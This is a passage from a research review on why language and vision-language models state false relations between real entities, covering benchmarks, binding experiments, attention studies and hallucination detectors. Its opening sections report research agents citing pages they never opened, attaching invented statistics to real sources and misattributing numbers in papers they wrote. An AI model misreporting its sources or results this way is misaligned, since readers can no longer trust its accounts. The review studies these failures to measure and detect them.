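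Models sometimes cite pages that they could have opened but didn't. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, according to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested whether reading more of each source improves support for claims, using a small model that could cite only the papers it was given. When the model saw 400 characters of each relevant paper, an automated judge found support for 37% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, the figure rose to 58%, which left about two in five claims unsupported even though every source was real.

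More searching can also make citations less likely to support the claim. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools. GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% with a limit of two uses to 17% with a limit of 150, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. At least 92% of the links worked at every setting.

Combining several pages may cause errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems, each made up of several agents that pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of extracts from single pages had errors, compared with 70.8% of sentences in notes that drew on several pages. The number of pages may not be the only reason, because the agents writing those notes ran on a weaker model than the one writing the final report.

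Cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. About 70% of the errors that AI-Q's main agent introduced were citation mistakes. The sentence agreed with the agent's notes, but its citation was missing or incomplete, or the notes lacked a source. TrajectoryKit uses a smaller model, and its errors were mostly invented content, often a made-up statistic attached to a real source.

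Numbers in research papers written by AI agents show a similar pattern. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 such numbers against the agents' own files. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the paper claimed. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would have passed 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

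### Checkers that accept the right topic

Most of these support rates come from automated judges, which make mistakes of their own. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested several checkers on 621 sentences from research reports. The checkers had to decide whether the scientific literature as a whole supported each sentence, which is a different question from whether the cited page does. All three of the checkers below used GPT-4.1:

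| | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Accepted sentences that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval (Huang and colleagues' own) | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |

GPT-Researcher is a deep research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking. It accepted nearly every supported sentence but also, by these figures, roughly three quarters of the unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to such agents accepting loose similarity of topic as support. FIRE, which relies on short extracts from search results, more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting supported sentences. DeepFact-Eval, which asks detailed follow-up questions about each document, accepted between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported sentences.

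The benchmark may favour DeepFact-Eval. Experts revised the benchmark's labels over three rounds after seeing verdicts and evidence from automated checkers, and in two of those rounds the checker was DeepFact-Eval.

The experts, working alone on reports in their own fields, were right about only 60.8% of 143 hidden test sentences. Since 120 of these contained planted errors, the experts probably accepted many false sentences. After the three rounds, their accuracy was 90.9%.

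### How much support is enough?

A source can also support only part of a sentence, or a weaker version of it. One report that Singha Roy and colleagues examined concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than an established one. A paper it cited reported that people preferred the newer model's pictures, but also that it scored lower on a standard test. A yes/no judge could reasonably decide either way on whether the paper supports the report's conclusion.

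Singha Roy and colleagues instead score each conclusion from 1, no stronger than the evidence in the cited documents, to 5, fundamentally misleading. On one set of research questions, 19.1% of Claude Opus 5.5's conclusions scored 1, 29.4% scored 2, 47.9% scored 3 and 3.6% scored 4. The model's support rate would be 19.1% if only a score of 1 counted as support, 48.5% if scores of 2 also counted, and 96.4% if scores of 3 did too. Broad conclusions are easier to overstate than single facts, so the choice of threshold probably matters less for ordinary citations.

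People agree fairly well when the categories are clear. Two annotators who checked about 120 HalluHard claims agreed on 93.5% of source decisions and 92.5% of support decisions. The automated judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of source decisions but only 87.9% of support decisions. Errors this large could not produce the gap between 6.4% and 51.6% for GPT-5.2 with search, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two systems whose support rates differ by a few points.

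The choice of judge matters even more when one verdict covers a whole paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge regrade the integrity of 30 papers written by AI agents. The second judge used a different model but the same instructions and criteria, and it passed twice as many papers as the original judge.

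## Why would a model get the things right and the relation wrong?

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why models state false relations between real things. One is that most specific relations appear rarely or never in the training data. Another is that models lose track of which property or role belongs to which thing. The third is that a model describing an image may keep attending to the parts where it found the objects and neglect the parts that show how they relate.

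All three explanations have some support. The experiments on binding are the strongest, because researchers can break binding and partly repair it inside a model, but these experiments mostly use coloured shapes and short lists of names. It is still unclear how far each explanation accounts for the false relations that models produce in ordinary use.

### More pairs than things

A thousand entities form 999,000 ordered pairs. If ten relations are possible for each pair, there are nearly ten million possible relational claims. Most of them are false, and no training text could cover them all. A model will therefore often have to judge a relational claim that never appeared in its training text, even when both entities appeared there many times.

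True relations are also rarer in text than the entities they connect. A sentence that states a fact about a person also mentions that person, so a person comes up at least as often as any single fact about them. If a training text mentions 100 people ten times each, with a new fact every time, each of the 1,000 facts appears only once.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that facts seen only once set a floor under a model's error rate. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. The floor is highest for a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur. If we take all the claims that such a model generates with a probability of one in a million, each of them also makes up, on average, one in a million of the claims in real text. With a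 probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × (true facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √n

where n is the number of training documents, M is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by n, and C measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

M estimates how much of any new text will consist of facts missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to assign about that much probability to claims absent from its training text. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all the unseen claims it generates are false. For example, if 20% of a million training documents contain a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every true fact, a model with a miscalibration of 5% would hallucinate at least 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 14%, of the time.

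The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that the training text has no errors, and that all the unseen claims are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also show that a separate bound holds for each type of fact. They do not compare existence claims with relational claims, so applying the result to that comparison is an inference. If particular relations appear only once more often than entities do, the floor under false relations should be higher than the floor under invented entities. (The bound for each type concerns its share of everything the model writes. To get an error rate per claim, we would have to divide by how often the model makes claims of that type.)

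The frequency of facts in training text is a poor guide, by itself, to what a model will make up. Kalai and Vempala compare facts about people's lunches, most of which appear only once, with titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times. There is no statistical reason for a model to invent titles, but models of that period often did. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as limited capacity.

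*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in trained models. The effect varied so much between models and datasets that the paper uses the bound only as a qualitative guide. Deliberately making a model less calibrated, by concentrating its probability on facts it had learned well, reduced its hallucinations. This is causal evidence for the trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but it does not show that the trade-off affects relations more than entities.

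The bound also leaves out many relations. It does not cover facts that follow a rule, and some relations nearly do, such as which country a landmark is in. Further training can reduce hallucination at the cost of calibration. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for errors when the model has a source text, because it could check its answer against the text. The same reasoning should apply when the model has a picture.

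### The usual relation instead of the one in the picture

Training data can still mislead a model about a picture by making some relations much more familiar than others. In *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with R-Bench, a set of yes/no questions about 4,034 photographs. They took the photographs from nocaps, a collection that models were unlikely to have trained on.

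To get plausible false questions, they gave a language model the captions of each photograph along with relations from COCO captions that shared two of their three parts with a true one. From (man, walking, bicycle), for example, this could produce (man, riding, bicycle). The language model wrote 24,897 questions, and about two weeks of filtering by hand left 11,651. Of these, 3,768 concern two particular objects, which the researchers marked on the picture with coloured boxes or masks. They also wrote existence questions for nocaps photographs using the POPE method. These are the accuracies on balanced sets, in per cent:

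| | Objects | Relations | Relations between boxed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.3 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 78.8 | 69.3 | 52.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.1 | 73.7 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 86.6 | 79.2 | 58.8 |

All four models did worse on relations than on objects, by about 3 to 9 points. *Mitigating Action-Relation Hallucinations in LVLMs via Relation-aware Visual Enhancement* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger gap. It tested four models on both objects and actions for each of 1,500 R-Bench photographs, and they scored above 90% on objects and about 15 points lower on actions.

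Wu and colleagues then examined which false relations LLaVA-1.5 accepted, and identified three kinds of co-occurrence that seem to cause errors:

- Two relations often occur together. A person who holds a hair dryer is usually drying their hair, and the model said so of a person who was only holding one.
- A subject often has a particular relation. Shown a cat in a football kit, the model wrongly agreed that a "soccer player" was kicking a ball, but it answered correctly when the question said "cat".
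- A relation often goes with a particular object. The model had trouble telling someone walking a bicycle from someone riding one, although it could easily tell a bicycle from a motorcycle.

In the plotted examples, such as relations involving a bus or a bicycle, the model was more likely to accept a false relation if that relation was common in the COCO captions. The captions also contain an average of only 1.3 relation words, compared with 3.6 object words. About 16% have no relation word, while fewer than 0.1% have no object word.

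This evidence is correlational. A common relation may also look more like what is in the picture, as riding a bicycle looks like walking one. The question about the cat is closer to an experiment because only one word changed, but it is one example. Wu and colleagues also tried pictures that contradict common sense, such as a motorcycle with one wheel. The models rejected the usual but false description between 9% and 50% of the time. Judging by those percentages, though, each model answered only 11 or 12 questions.

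Familiarity can help as well as hurt, as it did with frequent pairs of objects in Tri-HE. A model that relies on what usually happens will be right about typical pictures and wrong about unusual ones. We would therefore expect more errors on rare relations, even if the model had recognized both objects. The training objective may matter too, because LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, and CLIP's training rarely requires it to distinguish who does what.

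### Two shapes and two colours

Suppose one picture contains a red square and a blue circle, and another contains a blue square and a red circle. Both contain the same four features, which are red, blue, square and circle. To describe either picture correctly, a model also has to record which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

A model could use a separate code for every combination of features, such as one for "red square" and another for "blue square". With eight colours and eight shapes, this takes 64 codes. Relations would require far more, because 64 kinds of object and ten relations between two different kinds give 64 × 63 × 10, or 40,320, combinations. Alternatively, the model could reuse the same codes for "red" and "square" wherever they occur, which takes only 16 codes for the colours and shapes and lets it handle new combinations. But the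 codes of different objects can then get mixed up.

Relations need binding in the same way, because the model has to record which thing has which role. When this binding fails, the model names the right things but puts them in the wrong relation.

### How language models tag names and facts

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding in short texts. One text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to say where Bob lives. They proposed that the model adds a tag to its internal vector for each name and a matching tag to the vector for the country that goes with it:

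- vector for Alice = "Alice" + first name tag
- vector for France = "France" + first country tag
- vector for Bob = "Bob" + second name tag
- vector for Thailand = "Thailand" + second country tag

To answer a question about Bob, the model would then look for the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, they averaged over 500 examples to estimate the difference between the first and second tags. By adding this difference to one vector and subtracting it from the other, they could swap the tags without changing the names or countries. These are the shares of correct answers from a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, in per cent:

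| Tags swapped | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries | 0 | 3 |
| Names | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |
| Countries, using random vectors of the same size | 98 | 100 |

Because there were only two possible answers, an accuracy near zero means the model gave Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice. Swapping both kinds of tag restored the right pairs, and random vectors had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence that the tags hold the link between a person and a place, separately from the model's record of the person and the place.

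The experiment suggests one way natural mistakes could arise. When Feng and Steinhardt gave the two pairs very similar tags, accuracy fell to about 50%, so a text that led the model to produce tags that were too similar could confuse it. But the experiment does not show that faulty tags cause natural mistakes, because the unaltered model made almost none. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

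Longer lists are harder for models. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 groups of two or more items. A model could find who loves pie by using the fact that pie was in the second group, by looking up the group that contains "pie", or by following a direct pointer to "Ann". Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied internal activations from one text to another, and chose the texts so that each method would give a different answer.

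Position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, its signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the models relied more on the other two methods. These experiments are also causal, but they show how a model finds an answer, and the spread was observed in altered runs. If ordinary errors follow the same pattern, a model summarising a long list should tend to mistakenly attach a fact to a nearby name.

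All of this concerns relations in the text the model is reading. Feng and Steinhardt point out that a model answering from memory retrieves the fact from its weights. Faulty tags would therefore not explain why such a model gives the wrong birthplace.

### Objects that share features

Vision-language models find an object less reliably when they must match both its colour and its shape than when its colour alone sets it apart. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on visual search, a standard task in psychology. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, all the models found it every time, even among 50 other shapes. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially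 as the number grew. Crowding alone cannot explain this, because the first task was just as crowded.

Campbell and colleagues also had the models describe pictures of 8 to 15 objects and counted the "feature triplets", sets of three objects in which two share one feature and two share another. An example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the features might report a yellow X. The models made the most errors on pictures with the most triplets. The researchers varied the pictures experimentally by choosing the colours and shapes, but the result does not show what goes wrong inside the model.

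In another test, the models compared pairs of shapes and had to say whether the two matched in colour or shape. Campbell and colleagues put all the pairs in one picture or gave each pair its own. Here are the results in per cent, along with how often the models correctly listed all the features:

| | Relations, one picture | Relations, separate pictures | All features, one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
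| GPT-4V | 80 | 91 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 84 | 89 | 100 |

Separating the pairs helped every model with relations, as we would expect if other objects had been interfering. But Gemini listed every colour and shape correctly in the crowded picture and still got 16% of the relations wrong, so mixed-up features cannot explain all the errors. Some may come from trouble finding the objects that a question refers to, since Gemini scored only 81% when asked for one feature of one particular object.

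*Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) examined the internal processing of Qwen2-VL-7B as it completed captions that described every object in a grid but one. The model first identified the missing object's position, then used it to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Position seems to serve as the tag that links these features to the object. Swapping the position signals of two objects usually made the model give the wrong object's colour.

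When objects shared colours and shapes, the position signals were weaker and the model was less accurate. On grids of 16 objects, accuracy was 79% when the objects had little in common and 59% when they shared many features. Assouel and colleagues then replaced the weak signal with the average signal for the same position in the easier pictures, and accuracy rose to 70%. On grids of nine, it rose from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for the easier pictures. This is the most direct evidence that weak binding causes mistakes the model makes without interference. However, the replacement gives the model a clean signal of where to look, which is a large part of the task, and it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The experiment covered one model and simple shapes.

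According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), vision models are still markedly worse at binding than the human brain.

R-Bench's questions about boxed objects may show the same weakness in photographs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 71% when asked whether a relation held somewhere in the picture, but 53% when asked whether it held between two boxed objects. We would expect this gap from a model that detects riding but not who is riding. However, in a separate test LLaVA-1.5 named only 71% of boxed objects correctly, so it may have recognised both objects in only about half the cases (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50). It also answered "yes" to 92% of the questions about boxed objects.

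Binding helps explain why scenes with several objects are hard, but it is a weaker explanation of why relations are harder than attributes. Colours and shapes also have to be bound to the right object, and CLIP does about as badly when a caption swaps two attributes as when it swaps two objects. Binding can fail in more ways in a relational claim, though, because both entities need the right role.

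### Where a model looks as it writes

When a model writes a word, its attention weights determine how much each part of the input contributes. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, and researchers can measure how much attention each patch receives for each word.

In *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest*, Gong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first strengthened LLaVA-1.5's attention to the whole image. Its F1 score on POPE, which tests existence claims, rose steadily by 3.1 points. Its score on Reefknot, which tests relations, rose a little under mild strengthening and then fell back to about where it started. More attention to the image helps a model notice objects, but apparently does not direct it to the parts of the image that show how they are related.

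They then asked the model to describe how two objects in a picture relate, and compared the first 50 words or parts of words of 500 correct descriptions and 500 false ones. The model's attention moved around the image more during the correct descriptions, while it tended to stay on the same regions during the false ones. In a separate sample of about 1,000 descriptions, the model got 58% of the relations right when its attention moved least and 71% when it moved most.

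These comparisons are correlational. A picture in which the relation is easy to see might produce both more movement and more correct answers. The measure of movement is also crude. It numbers the patches row by row, so a shift of one patch to the right counts as 1, while a shift of one patch down counts as 24.

To test for a causal effect, Gong and colleagues mixed the attention from the previous step into the current one. Mixing also changes how concentrated the attention is, so they ran a control that matched the concentration using only current attention. These are the scores on Reefknot's yes/no questions:

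| Weight of the previous step | Attention carried forward | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 0.25 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| 0.75 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| 1 | 47.7 | 55.9 |

At full strength, the score fell by about 17 points, to roughly the level of random guessing. The control fell by 8.5 points, so about half of the drop came from carrying attention forward rather than from the change in concentration.

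This shows that persistent attention can cause relation errors, but not that it causes most of the errors an unaltered model makes. Yes/no questions are also not well suited to testing an explanation about writing, since the model usually gives its answer in the first word. The test used only relation questions, so it doesn't show whether carrying attention forward would hurt existence claims just as much.

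Gong and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. It strengthens the contribution of patches whose attention has recently risen and slightly weakens that of patches that have dominated for some time. It raised three models' scores by 2.7 to 2.8 points on yes/no questions and by 2.3 to 3.0 points on multiple-choice questions. If persistence were the main cause of false relations, we might expect a larger gain, although the remedy may correct persistence only partly.

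The remedy also helped with objects, raising LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 83.3% to 90.5%, a larger gain than in its relation score. But on Hal-Eval, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, relations gained more than objects, attributes or events. Persistent attention may therefore be a general problem that isn't specific to relations. Another result also complicates the attention explanation. In one comparison, strengthening attention to the whole image made attention move less but still raised the relation score slightly, from 64.4 to 64.7.

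Qin and colleagues blame the errors on too little attention to the image. In LLaVA-1.5, image patches made up 88% of the input but received only 4% to 16% of the attention after the first two layers. To find the parts of the network that respond to actions, they changed the verb in a question, for example from "hold" to "ride", and recorded which attention heads (units that compute attention weights) shifted their focus on the image. Disabling those heads sharply reduced accuracy on actions, while disabling random heads did much less harm. This is causal evidence that the heads matter for actions, but not that a lack of attention causes the errors.

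They then strengthened attention only to the regions that these heads picked out. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MMRel's action questions about real photographs rose from 71.1% to 78.1%. Without a step that excluded background regions, it rose only to 74.9%. This fits the finding that where a model's attention goes within an image matters more than how much attention the image gets in total. But when Gong and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description and tried it on Reefknot, which includes positions as well as actions, the yes/no score rose by only 0.8 points. The rebuilt version may differ from the original, but the size of the benefit depends on the test.

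### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations lead us to expect errors under different conditions:

| Change to the test | If habit from training is the cause | If binding is the cause | If persistent attention is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show an unusual relation between the same objects | More errors, towards the usual relation | Little change | Little change |
| Add similar objects in other relations | Little change | More errors, with roles or features swapped | Possibly more errors |
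| Ask for the relation after a long description of something else | Little change | Little change | More errors |

The kind of mistake can also help show its cause. Imagine a photograph of a man walking a bicycle next to a woman carrying one. If a model defaults to the usual relation between a person and a bicycle, its caption would describe the man as riding. If it mixes up the two people, its caption would describe him as carrying the bicycle. Many existing tests cannot distinguish these causes. If the woman were riding, for example, both would produce the same false claim that the man is riding.

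Researchers could test for persistent attention by asking about the man and his bicycle either immediately or after the model has described the buildings behind him. Jiang and colleagues found that invented events make up a larger share of the errors in longer descriptions. But attention may not be the cause, because a longer description also gives the model more chances to fall back on habit and fill in what usually happens.

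Binding and attention may be closely connected. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* that when Qwen2.5-VL-7B searches for a shape, its attention goes mainly to other shapes that share the target's colour or form. They trained models to write the coordinates of each object in turn before answering, which made the models attend to one object at a time. This eliminated the binding errors in tests of counting and visual search. The same training should also help if the problem is attention that fails to move, so its success does not favour one explanation over the other.

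Of the three explanations, only training data applies when a model answers from memory, because the model has no picture to search and no text in which to match names with facts. For pictures, any of these tests would also need existence questions about the same images. A change that lowered relation and existence scores equally would point to a general cause of error but wouldn't explain why models do worse on relations.

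## Can methods that catch false entities also catch false relations?

Methods that catch false entities also catch some false relations, mainly those in which a real name or date is in the wrong place. They are probably worse at catching claims in which every name is right and only the relation between them is wrong, but few researchers have measured this separately. In most tests that separate the types of error, detectors do worse on relations than on objects or invented names. But on real mistakes made by a recent model, most detectors missed wrong colours and wrong objects about as often as wrong relations, so relations seem to be one of several weaknesses.

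### Flagging a false name as the model writes it

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that flags false names, dates, citations and other entities while a model is writing. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. It has to classify each word as it appears, so it targets entities rather than whole claims, which are often complete only at the end of a sentence.

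To train it, they needed text with the false entities marked. They had five open models answer thousands of questions about scientific topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer and searched the web for evidence. An entity counted as false if Claude found it wrong or could not verify it. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unaltered entities.

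For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe computes

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

where **h** is the vector of activations at that token in a late layer, **w** and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The result, p, estimates the probability that the token belongs to a false entity. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last two digits may be wrong. A stronger version of the probe also makes small trainable changes to the model itself.

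Obeso and colleagues measured performance by AUC-ROC, the chance that a detector gives a false entity a higher score than a true one. Random guessing would give 50%. On long answers, the stronger probe reached 89% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 90% for one with 70 billion. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 10% of the true entities, it caught 68% of the false ones for the smaller model and 72% for the larger.

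Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them false. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 14 of the false entities and 8 of the true ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues do not consider this performance reliable enough for practical use.

### What an entity probe can do with a false relation

Obeso and colleagues describe relational errors as the main limitation of their approach. They write that when a sentence falsely links two real entities, there is "no single hallucinated entity to detect". This is clearly true of a wrong-relation error such as "Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain", where both names are right.

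This limitation applies less to relations that are false because they name the wrong entity. Claude is instructed to label an entity correct only if it exists and fits the sentence, so it should mark "Chelsea" as false in "Messi played for Chelsea", even though the club is real. The probe learns from these labels, and wrong-entity errors seem to be the most common kind of false relation in written answers.

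The probe's results on trivia questions suggest that it learns to catch false relations. A wrong answer to a trivia question usually names a real person or place that does not fit the question. The stronger probe reached an AUC-ROC of 97% on these answers for the smaller Llama and 98% for the larger one. However, Obeso and colleagues made the test easier by keeping only questions that a model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

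Claude also marked some errors that contain no false name. Half of the passages it marked were at most five tokens long, but the longer ones often contained a false relation. Examples include "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" and a phrase blaming a particular senator for the Senate's failure to ratify something. The probe can in principle flag such a phrase, since only one of its tokens has to score highly. But Obeso and colleagues don't report a separate score for these cases, so we don't know how many the probe catches.

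Obeso and colleagues also tested whether the probe transfers to mathematics, where a wrong solution contains no false entity. The stronger probe reached an AUC-ROC of 88% for both models without any training on mathematics. They suggest that it may have learned a more general signal of correctness. Solution length could also explain the result, because they gave each solution the highest score of any of its tokens. Harder problems probably need longer solutions, which have more chances of producing a high score and are also more likely to be wrong. For the smaller Llama, sampling ten answers and measuring how much they disagreed reached 85%.

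Probes also transfer imperfectly from one kind of factual text to another. Simpler probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 10 points lower on long answers than those trained on long answers. A probe trained on few false relations of a certain kind may therefore miss them, even if the model's activations contain the information needed to detect them.

### Does a signal for truth carry over to comparisons?

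If models have one internal signal for truth, a probe that learns it from one kind of claim should also work on others. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a signal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements that the models were very likely to understand, which included relational claims such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four".

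They first showed that the activations at the end of a statement affect whether a model calls it true. For example, they replaced the activations for the false statement that Chicago is in Canada with those for the true statement that Toronto is. This made the model more likely to answer "TRUE". They then averaged the activations for true statements and for false ones, and took the difference:

**θ** = **μ**(true) − **μ**(false)

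This difference is a "truth direction". A probe classifies a new statement by how far its activations point along **θ**.

A probe of this kind may detect something that merely correlates with truth in its training data. Marks and Tegmark give the example of close association. A probe trained on statements about cities might only detect that "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated. It would then do well on "Beijing is in China" but badly on "Beijing is not in China", because the association is the same in both. Such a probe could miss a false relation between two things that often appear together.

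Comparisons of numbers show a similar problem. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines the published results and compares them with a classifier that sees only the wording:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
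| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| Both comparisons | Spanish words and their meanings | 49% | 97% | 97% |

An accuracy of 7% is far worse than guessing. The probe seems to have learned which number was bigger, regardless of which comparison the sentence made. A statement that starts with a large number is usually true with "larger than" and false with "smaller than", which is also why the wording alone gives 0%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in a common direction for both comparisons, but a probe trained on one comparison was still only slightly better than guessing on the other.

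Training on both comparisons solved the problem. The resulting probes were 97% accurate on translations, which don't involve numbers. The activations therefore contain a signal that works across relations, but a probe learns it only if its training data rule out the shortcuts.

Later work suggests that the number of steps needed to check a claim matters more than whether the claim is relational. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on city statements at every layer of four small Llama and Gemma models. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on ordinary statements but got negated ones almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds. They also worked on statements joining two facts about cities with "and".

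The probes did much worse on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and on arithmetic with several operations. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and fail when a model has to compute and store intermediate results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on single facts worked on pairs joined by "and" and somewhat less well on pairs joined by "or".

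In these studies, a model reads statements, most of them about facts it has learned. A truth direction shows at best whether the model treats a statement as true. If the model has learned a false relation, or has no information about that relation, the probe may find no sign that the statement is false.

### Objects, attributes and relations in pictures

Vision-language models also have internal signals that help to detect errors. Park and Li (2025), in *GLSIM*, use them to find objects that a caption mentions but the picture does not show. Their method needs no training. For each object word, it compares the model's vector for the word with a vector that summarises the whole picture and question, and with the image patches most closely connected to the word. For LLaVA-1.5, the score is

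0.6 × similarity to the whole scene + 0.4 × average similarity to the patches

A low score suggests that the object is missing. The two parts can correct each other. In a picture of a birthday party, a dining table fits the scene, but no patch looks much like one. In another picture, a motorcycle's leather seat resembles a handbag, but a handbag doesn't fit the scene.

Park and Li also tried the method on attributes and relations by averaging the scores over a phrase such as "a red car" or "a cat sitting on a table". These are the AUC-ROC scores, in per cent:

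| | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7 | 77.2 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.8 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1 | 74.1 | 69.0 |

The scores are highest for objects, lower for attributes and lowest for relations. Four of the five other methods that Park and Li tested also did worse on relations than on attributes for all three models. The fifth, which uses only the model's uncertainty about the next word, scored close to chance on both.

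The object scores aren't directly comparable with the attribute and relation scores, because people labelled the objects in 5,000 images, while GPT-4o labelled the attributes and relations in 500. Mistakes by GPT-4o would make the method look worse on attributes and relations. Averaging probably hurts relations more than attributes, because relational phrases are longer, so a single wrong word affects the average less.

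The method also has no obvious way to check a relation. If a cat is under a table, the words "cat" and "table" should both match the picture well, even if the caption gets their positions wrong. Scores of around 70% are therefore surprisingly high. The vector for a word may contain some information about the earlier words in the phrase, since the model has already processed them. Some of the false relations may also have involved an object missing from the picture, which the method is designed to find.

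### Naming an error and noticing it

Detectors that work on text show a similar order. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and had a language model plant one error in each. An entity edit replaces a name, a relation edit changes how things are connected, and a sentence edit adds a statement that the original does not support. Native speakers checked the results. These are some of the accuracies in English, in per cent:

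| | Answers: entity | relation | sentence | Summaries: entity | relation | sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 87 | 74 | 90 | 79 | 68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94 | 84 | 70 | 87 | 75 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 78 | 64 | 82 | 70 | 56 |
| Mistral 7B | 78 | 66 | 53 | 70 | 58 | 45 |

All 14 models did best on entity edits and worst on sentence edits, in every language and on both tasks. But this result doesn't measure fact-checking. Each model gets the original text alongside the edited one and has to name the type of edit. It can do this without checking whether either text is true, or even deciding whether there is an error.

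Models that fail this test are therefore often likely to have noticed the edit but named the wrong type. An added statement should be easy to notice when the original is alongside, yet models did worst on these edits. The test also counts changes to attributes such as dates and quantities as relation edits. Mishra and colleagues count dates as entities, so a model that followed their scheme would notice a changed date but wrongly label it an entity edit. GPT-4o scored highest, but it also made the edits, which Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge may have helped it.

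Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, tested something closer to fact-checking. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 90,000 examples, and GPT-4o had inserted an error into two thirds of them. The detector receives a task and a response, without the correct version, and has to determine whether the response contains an error, classify the error as one of 11 types and mark the wrong words. The following table gives the percentage results for factual errors. Recall is the share of errors that the detector both found and classified correctly, and the last column gives the results when it also received a relevant Wikipedia passage.

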